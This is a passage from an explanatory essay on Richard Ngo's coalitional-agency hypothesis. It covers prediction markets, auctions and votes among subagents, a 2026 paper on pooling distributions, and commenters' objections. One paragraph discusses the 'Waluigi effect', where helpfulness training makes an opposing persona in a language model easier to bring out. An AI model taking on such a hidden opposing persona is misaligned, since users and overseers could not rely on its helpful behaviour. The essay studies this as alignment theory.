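The second path starts inside a single active inference agent. Ngo defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. The more consistency we demand, the smaller the subagents are. They can range from someone's beliefs and desires about one object to whole ideologies.

When subagents make conflicting predictions, the standard approach is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident. This gives subagents a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two subagents have equal weight, and one puts the chance of rain at 60% and the other at 40%. The first can raise the average to 60% by saying 80%, and the second can then lower it to 40% by saying 0%.

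Ngo prefers a prediction market. A share in "rain" pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as the market's probability of rain. Traders buy shares they think are underpriced and sell shares they think are overpriced. (Ngo's essay reverses the two.) A trader who believes rain is 70% likely expects to make 20 cents on a share that costs 50 cents. Traders also profit by correcting inconsistent prices. If "rain" costs 60 cents and "no rain" costs 50 cents, a trader who sells one of each collects $1.10 and must pay out exactly $1.

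The formal model Ngo has in mind is Garrabrant induction, in which computer programs trade shares in mathematical statements whose truth is not yet known. The one condition on prices is that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Many sensible habits of belief follow from this condition, but only in the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

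Ngo's use of the market faces another difficulty, because his traders care about more than profit. If prices guide what the whole agent does, a subagent may pay to distort them. For example, suppose a subagent dreads a planned hike and thinks rain is 50% likely. It buys ten shares that each pay $1 if it rains, which pushes the price up to 70 cents, and the agent cancels the hike. The subagent expects to lose at most $2 on the trade, and it may accept that loss to avoid the hike.

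### Auctions for actions

Ngo thinks a market that makes predictions can't also choose actions, even though active inference treats actions as predictions. A trader can profit by predicting any one part of a complex plan, but carrying out the plan requires coordinating every part, so a single plan has to control the whole agent for a while.

Active inference gives control to the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Ngo says he is "pretty confused" about how this works, but strongly suspects that it isn't incentive-compatible. If the plan with the best score gets full control, a subagent whose plan is worth 0.5 has an incentive to claim 0.7 to beat a rival's plan worth 0.6. He doesn't prove this, and the answer depends on who supplies the scores, so this is another open question.

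His remedy is to make subagents pay for control. He takes it from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), who wanted a theory of choice for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, an agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. Each of a set of hypotheses recommends an option and promises a reward, which serves as its bid. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays the agent its bid and keeps the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth.

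If a hypothesis with a wealth of 0.5 promises 0.5 and delivers 0.2, it has 0.2 left and can't promise more than that next time. Small allowances let failed hypotheses try again. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited total over time, but the allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent loses almost no reward per round to broken promises. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a quick calculation can identify an option that reliably yields at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches that amount. An agent choosing between a fixed sum and a bet on a remote binary digit of π learns to take the bet only when the sum is below one half, assuming it can't predict the digits.

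Ngo says that rational subagents will never bid more than the reward they expect. A reader objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead the others and gain more later. This theory assumes that agents aim only at the reward from the current decision, so it excludes such strategies without showing that they fail. The wealth limit gives some protection because every bluff costs money, and the long-run results hold even if some of the hypotheses are bluffers. But those results don't protect the agent over any particular stretch of time. Aiming only at the current reward is also a poor fit for an agent whose best plans involve losses now to gain more later.

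Underbidding is also a problem, because the auction is "first-price", meaning that winners pay their own bids. A subagent that expects a reward of 0.8 and knows that its rival will bid 0.5 does best by bidding 0.51. Close competition would push bids up towards the rewards that subagents actually expect, but a subagent with an unusually good plan has little reason to reveal how good the plan is.

### Votes for values

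The auction also needs someone to decide how much reward a plan has earned, and subagents with different goals will disagree about that. A market can't settle this disagreement, because no later observation shows which values were correct. One reader suggested adding a market in "shouldness" alongside the one in probability, but conceded that its bets would have to be settled by whatever the coalition eventually decided.

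Ngo would have the subagents vote. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes an imaginary parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and then vote under a rule Ngo calls random-ballot voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

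Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about vertebrates, 10 care about all animals, and 20 forbid pork. They think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Only the 10 delegates who care about all animals insist on it, but no one strongly objects to it.

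Compromise can benefit everyone in this system. Suppose two equal subagents each have a favourite option that is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5. If both instead vote for a compromise worth 0.7 to each, each gets 0.7 for certain. Ngo says that pairs of subagents therefore have an incentive to switch together, and that repeating this many times would build a hierarchy of coalitions.

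However, each would rather the other did the switching:

| | B votes for its favourite | B votes for the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| **A votes for its favourite** | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.85, B 0.35 |
| **A votes for the compromise** | A 0.35, B 0.85 | A 0.7, B 0.7 |

A does better by voting for its own favourite whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This incentive makes random-ballot voting honest, but it also makes compromise hard, because any deal between them has to be enforceable. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asked what could bind subagents without an outside enforcer. He suggested that keeping promises might sustain itself, since an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep its current ones.

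Bargaining also makes threats possible, as Ngo acknowledges. Suppose A finds an option worth 0.9 to itself and −2 to B, and threatens to vote for it unless B gives way. If B refuses and votes for its own favourite, A expects 0.45, only slightly less than before, but B expects −0.5. B would be better off accepting a "compromise" that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Subagents can therefore win concessions by starting from extreme positions.

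In Newberry and Ord's proposal, delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. This preserves the incentive to compromise without letting a fringe view win by luck, but it works only because Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates don't know this. Ngo's subagents learn from experience, so they would presumably find out.

He also describes a way to use the vote without a draw. The vote shares form a probability distribution over outcomes, like the goals of an active inference agent, and the coalition can judge a plan by how far its likely results diverge from that distribution. If half the votes go to A's favourite outcome and half to B's, the ideal plan produces each outcome half the time. On the divergence measure used earlier in the tea example, any plan that might produce the compromise would score infinitely badly, because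 nobody voted for the compromise. The subagents therefore have to find every outcome worth considering when they negotiate before the vote.

### Do the two paths meet?

In his coalitional agency hypothesis, Ngo conjectures that utility maximizers bargaining under ideal conditions over how to make decisions would, in many cases, arrive at something like a system of markets, auctions and votes. The coalition's beliefs would then be the prices in its market, and its goals would be the result of its vote.

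The coalition needs some such result to pass Kulveit's test, because otherwise it can't join a larger coalition as an agent. It could then trade in a larger market and divide its ballot in a larger vote. It would still differ somewhat in kind from its original members, because a coalition that wants each of two outcomes half the time is not maximizing expected utility over those outcomes. The phrases "in many cases" and "something like" also make the hypothesis hard to refute until someone states it more precisely.

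The one piece of supporting work that Ngo cites is Andrew Critch's negotiable reinforcement learning. The name comes from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how a machine should act for two people who disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. They proved that its policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it always chooses the action that maximizes

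*w*_A × P_A × E_A + *w*_B × P_B × E_B.

P_A is the probability Alice originally assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, and E_A is her expected utility, calculated from her own beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way, so each person's influence grows or shrinks depending on how well they predicted events.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake that Alice is 90% sure is red and Bob is 90% sure is green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Suppose the robot starts by giving each of them a weight of 0.5, and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all. If the cake is green, Bob gets it all. Before the colour is known, each expects 0.9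 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split.

If more cakes follow and neither person changes their predictions, the weights develop like this:

| Cakes seen so far | Alice's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Red, red | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Red, green | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ngo takes this as evidence that bargaining over incentive-compatible procedures leads by default to some version of a prediction market. Alice's and Bob's weights do change as their money would in a betting market. Suppose they each bet $50 on the colour of the cake, dividing their money between red and green according to their own probabilities, and the pot is split in proportion to how much each bet on the right colour. If the cake is red, Alice gets $90 and Bob gets $10, the same ratio as their new weights.

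But the theorem also supports the view that Ngo rejects. Before any cake appears, the robot's policy maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with fixed weights and each expectation based on that person's own beliefs. The weights shift later only because the robot takes account of what it sees. Critch and Russell show that Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which both people have the same beliefs. Their theorem thus repairs cousin_it's argument for merging, which failed when Alice and Bob disagreed about the weather.

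Their result also doesn't cover auctions or votes, and it relies on conditions that Ngo thinks real agents don't meet. Alice and Bob must know each other's beliefs, and the robot must carry out the policy they agreed on. If Bob can lie about his beliefs, he should pretend to be less certain than he is. Suppose he claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is green, he still has enough weight to get all of it. If it is red, his weight falls only to 0.36, and the robot splits the cake. He now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than she would get from always splitting the cake.

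Critch and Russell's arrangement is therefore a full policy, the first form in Ngo's table, rather than an incentive-compatible procedure. They add that such contracts will help only if both sides are willing to honour them after the bets are settled. To support his hypothesis, Ngo would need to show that agents who can lie and break their word would still choose to bet their influence this way, and would also adopt his auctions and votes.

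## What has been proved since, and must capable agents be coalitions?

The theorems that Ngo has published since the essay concern when several agents can merge so that every one of them gains. This is a simpler question, and answering it doesn't test his markets, auctions and votes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) covers what happens when a fixed formula combines the agents, without lying, bidding or bargaining. Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor work at the University of Chicago, and the paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

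### Merging probability distributions

An agent in this model is a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution represents both what the agent expects and what it wants. The agent acts by drawing an outcome from it, and its utility for each outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. Lee and colleagues chose logarithms because language models learn by maximizing the log-probability of their training text. This choice fits the first stage of training better than the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

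There are two standard ways to merge distributions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, using weights β that add up to one. Linear pooling takes a weighted average:

*P*(*o*) = β₁*P*₁(*o*) + … + βₙ*P*ₙ(*o*).

Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted product, which it divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities sum to one:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*.

The second formula suits neural networks. A language model gives each possible next word a score, exponentiates the scores and rescales the results into probabilities. If several parts of the network each add to the scores, the output is a logarithmic pool.

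A member's welfare under the pool is the average of its own log-probabilities, weighted by how likely the pool makes each outcome. The member gains if this is higher than its welfare under its own distribution. Suppose a person's sociable and studious subagents have equal weight in deciding how to spend the evening:

| | Stay in | Party | Library | Welfare of each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
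| Sociable subagent alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.540 |
| Studious subagent alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.540 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.902 | 0.049 | 0.049 | −0.509 |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.805 |

Both subagents gain from the logarithmic pool. Each nearly vetoes the other's outing, so the pool gives staying in a higher probability than either did alone. In general, a member's gain is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, minus the pool's divergence from the member's own distribution. Here the entropy falls from 0.540 to 0.389 and the divergence is 0.120, so each gains 0.031.

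The linear pool makes both worse off, and Lee and colleagues prove that whenever it makes some members better off, it makes others worse off. The average of different distributions is always more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so the weighted sum of the members' gains is negative.

### When can everyone gain?

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit every member either. A member then gains only if the pool assigns its preferred outcome a higher probability than the member does, but the pooled probability always lies between the members' own. If one subagent assigns a 60% probability to staying in and the other assigns 90%, the pooled probability is 79%, so the first gains and the second loses. If they prefer different outcomes, neither gains.

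With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, as in the table. The proof uses the table's pattern, in which the members share a favourite outcome and each has a private alternative that the others consider very unlikely.

Members with different favourites sometimes gain too. Suppose one subagent gives a party 42%, dinner with a friend 38% and a concert 20%. The other gives the library 42%, the same dinner 38% and a lecture 20%. Each gives each of the other's two remaining options a probability of one in a million. The pool then gives dinner a probability of 99%, and each subagent's welfare rises from −1.054 to −1.005. They reach a compromise without the enforceable deal that Ngo's voters needed. But the gain depends on each subagent nearly vetoing the options that only the other favours. If each gave those options a probability of one in ten thousand, both would lose.

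Some groups of agents can't all gain from pooling, whatever their weights. If three agents are each 98% sure of a different outcome, each gains only if the pool gives that agent's outcome a probability above 98%, and the pool can do this for at most one of them.

### Does the model work at every scale?

A pool is a probability distribution, like its members, so it can join a larger pool. This satisfies Kulveit's condition that wholes and parts be the same type of thing. Ngo's voting rule didn't obviously meet that condition. Lee and colleagues also prove that replacing a member with subagents leaves the larger pool unchanged if pooling the subagents gives that member's distribution and their weights add up to its weight.

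Gains don't carry over in the same way. Suppose the sociable subagent consists of a partygoer and a homebody, each with half its weight:

| | Stay in | Party | Library | Welfare alone | Welfare in the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partygoer | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.84 |
| Homebody | 0.941 | 0.056 | 0.003 | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| Sociable subagent | 0.800 | 0.190 | 0.010 | −0.54 | −0.51 |

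The sociable subagent gains from joining the studious one, but both of its own parts lose. Lee and colleagues prove a weaker general claim, that a member can gain while one of its subagents loses. Subagents similar enough to a member that gains will also gain, but the paper leaves open what other conditions would protect subagents from losing. Lee and colleagues say a fully recursive theory would need to preserve both the pool and everyone's gains, which theirs doesn't do in general.

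The model also makes subagents too easy to find. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be the pool of any number of different subagents, even if we choose some of them in advance. Requiring every subagent to gain doesn't settle which ones are real, because we can make small changes to them that cancel out, so the pool stays the same and every subagent still gains. Researchers looking for subagents inside a network would therefore need evidence beyond the network's output probabilities.

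Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite character. They prove that an opposing component must gain weight if a benevolent component gains weight, the components that agree with it lose none, and overall behaviour barely changes. For small changes, bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone. They caution that these "personas" are parts of a probability model and that the result doesn't identify any such component in a real network.

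### What does this add to the essay?

The results depend heavily on what counts as a gain. If the sociable subagent could choose an outcome, it would always stay in, for a welfare of −0.223, which is better than anything the pool offers. If it wanted outcomes to match its goal distribution, like the active inference agent that preferred an 80% chance of tea, it would already have a perfect match on its own. By either standard, it has no reason to join. The gains appear only because the members draw outcomes at random while the model scores the results by expected utility.

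Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen member decides. A random dictatorship is close to the essay's random-ballot vote. If subagents divide their votes in proportion to their own distributions, the outcome is a linear pool, and by the theorem they can't all gain. But Ngo's voters were supposed to bargain and change their votes first, which the theorem doesn't cover.

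The method that does let everyone gain adds up weighted utilities. Ngo resisted this in the essay, and the paper cites Harsanyi to support it. But the pool turns the sum back into probabilities instead of maximizing it, so it still sometimes goes to the party or the library.

Logarithmic pooling also fails the essay's test of incentive compatibility. If the studious subagent reports a probability of 0.0001 for the party instead of its true 0.01, and adds the difference to the library, its true welfare in the pool rises from −0.51 to −0.32. The theorems therefore don't support the conjecture that bargaining agents would arrive at markets, auctions and votes.

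They also don't address Ngo's complaint that utility theory can't handle new concepts. The model's list of outcomes is fixed, so it has as much trouble as a utility function does with the medieval believer who stops believing in heaven.

### Do capable agents need subagents?

A distribution is easy to split, but that doesn't settle whether agents have subagents in the sense that matters to Ngo. Cole Wyeth, another researcher on the theory of agency, had heard Ngo defend coalitional agency at a conference. He argued in a comment that subagents in this sense must be substantial enough to negotiate over distinct objectives, and that their compromises must decide what the agent does. He thought many capable agents were nothing like this.

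One of his examples was a simple chess engine, which searches through possible moves and scores positions with a formula written by its programmers. It has separate beliefs and goals and no subagents. Another was an approximation of AIXI. AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computation, but the approximation learned a variety of games from scratch.

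Wyeth also pointed out that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the regress never ends. Without a lowest level, it isn't clear that the definition distinguishes agents from other things, since the molecules in any material could be said to cooperate.

Wyeth's remaining argument was that a coalition whose members are bound tightly enough is no longer a coalition. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialized jobs, but it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Wyeth expected strong optimization to turn subagents into parts of a single machine in the same way, because intelligence is useful for learning about the world and achieving goals, and internal disputes get in the way. A coalition like Garrabrant's married couple might also pick a leader at random and become an ordinary utility maximizer.

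Ngo accepted that there is a lowest level, made up of subagents with simple tasks such as recognizing shapes or picking up a cup. These tasks are so simple that the subagents rarely need new concepts. The cup subagent plans about one second ahead, and he was willing to call it a utility maximizer that scores 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. This ends the regress, but it means that not every agent is a coalition.

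Ngo responded to the leadership point by saying that choosing a leader at random is far from Pareto-optimal. Whether it is depends on the agents' utility functions. If Alice and Bob have square-root utilities and toss a coin for ten cakes, each has an expected utility of 1.58, whereas an even split would give each of them 2.24. If their utilities are linear, the toss is as good as the split. Ngo added that countries often fall into dictatorship, but other countries tend to overtake them. Another reader thought the advantage of not being a dictatorship might disappear once AI can do most human work.

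Ngo and Wyeth disagreed mainly about how an agent should handle incompatible concepts. If one subagent produces a clever, convoluted plan, Ngo wants another to be able to object that its own rules of thumb predict failure, even if it can't find the flaw in the plan's terms. Forcing both subagents into one set of concepts would probably lose something that one of them considered important, as often happens when political factions merge. Wyeth agreed that an agent might keep several incompatible models, but saw no reason for them to conflict. He expected some other data structure or algorithm could combine them.

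Ngo thinks the need for such objections disappears only when an agent plans almost perfectly. The chess program Stockfish can ignore ordinary chess wisdom because it has calculated so many lines of play. He expects coalitional and AIXI-like agents to converge at that limit, but says AIXI becomes relevant only once an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish does in chess. He thinks that level of planning is well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

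Wyeth asked whether Ngo was then claiming only that, as an internal structure, a coalition is a robust way to act roughly like an agent with beliefs and goals, which Wyeth would have found plausible. Ngo said no, because nobody yet knows what "roughly" means for agents that have to learn new concepts.

The chess engine shows that subagents aren't necessary for every capable agent, but we can learn little from it about agents that invent concepts. The same is true of the AIXI approximation, which searches a class of models fixed in advance. Wyeth's evidence from machine learning is also weak. He thought the drawbacks of "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, outweighed their benefits, but leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already used the design. This doesn't prove Ngo right, because developers train the subnetworks together on a shared objective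 and the subnetworks don't bargain.

Wyeth later came to doubt that Bayesian reasoning, on which AIXI relies, is a complete theory of intelligence. An agent that is part of the world probably can't include the full truth about that world among its hypotheses. In that case, Bayesian learning is just one principled way to combine advice from imperfect experts, and he saw advantages in others, including Garrabrant induction. This brought him closer to Ngo's use of prediction markets, but he remained unconvinced that coalitional agency was the right direction.

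### Would a coalition keep its goals?

Jeremy Gillen, another commenter, wanted to judge theories of agency by how useful they are for building safe AI, since all of them are flexible enough to explain almost anything. For example, he wanted a theory to help people design an agent whose goals stay the same when it discovers new facts and concepts. He expected it to be hard to show that a coalition's goals would remain stable, because conflict among imperfectly rational subagents is messy and depends on details. He granted that rival theories haven't solved this problem either.

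Lee and colleagues prove that if everyone gains from a pool, then any sufficiently similar pool also has a set of members who all gain. This is only limited reassurance, because the model's outcomes are fixed and Gillen was worried about discoveries that could change an agent's concepts completely. Another reader questioned whether goals should stay fixed at all, since someone might endorse a process of reflection and accept whatever changes it made to their goals.

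Vladimir Nesov objected that an agent doesn't need to be built as a coalition to get the benefits of one. A single agent could choose which other agents, or even which computations, to listen to, and then act as a coalition of them would want. Listening to a computation, in his sense, means committing to use its result in a certain way before knowing what the result is.

Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with each other. One personnel policy can govern how people in a company treat each other, and thinking about the company makes it easier to see political battles over that policy. He expects agents that listen to each other to form clusters too, and thinks calling something an individual already means picking out a cluster. Nesov replied that we still wouldn't define individuals as companies or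 say that only companies have agency. The analogy is a good reason to study coalitions, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must be one. Nesov admitted his alternative was mostly an intuition.

### Ngo's position in 2026

In *On Goal-Models*, published in February 2026, Ngo proposes replacing utility functions with "goal-models". A goal-model is the same type of thing as a model of the world, but it represents how an agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

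Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function can score almost any world, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. A goal-model, such as an architect's vision of a cathedral, includes how all the parts fit together, but the architect may not be able to use it to score a very different cathedral or compare gambles between two cathedrals. The architect can still keep moving towards the ideal, much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

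This works best near the goal. A student who hopes to run a large company must first choose between distant plans, which looks more like using a utility function. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by protecting their identities, picking plans that fit beliefs such as "I'm a good person". When a commenter asked where identities come from, he said that new ones fit with older ones, and that the earliest come from what the brain once rewarded. He also thinks that people who share the right kind of identity can act together as a "distributed agent".

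Ngo keeps the idea of a coalition in *On Goal-Models*, where he says that describing a world-model only by the observations it predicts is like describing a parliament only by the laws it produces, when the interesting part is how its members disagree and compromise. He considers a type of network whose nodes can contradict each other, and which settles on the distribution that minimizes their total inconsistency, but he is suspicious of any such global measure and would rather have most conflicts resolved locally. The same suspicion should apply to logarithmic pooling, because Lee and colleagues show that the pool is the distribution with the smallest weighted total divergence from its members' distributions.

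Ngo still believes in the larger project. In August 2026, he wrote that agency follows the same principles at every scale. He therefore thinks findings from economics, sociology and politics can greatly help technical work on AI alignment, and that alignment research can help those fields in return.
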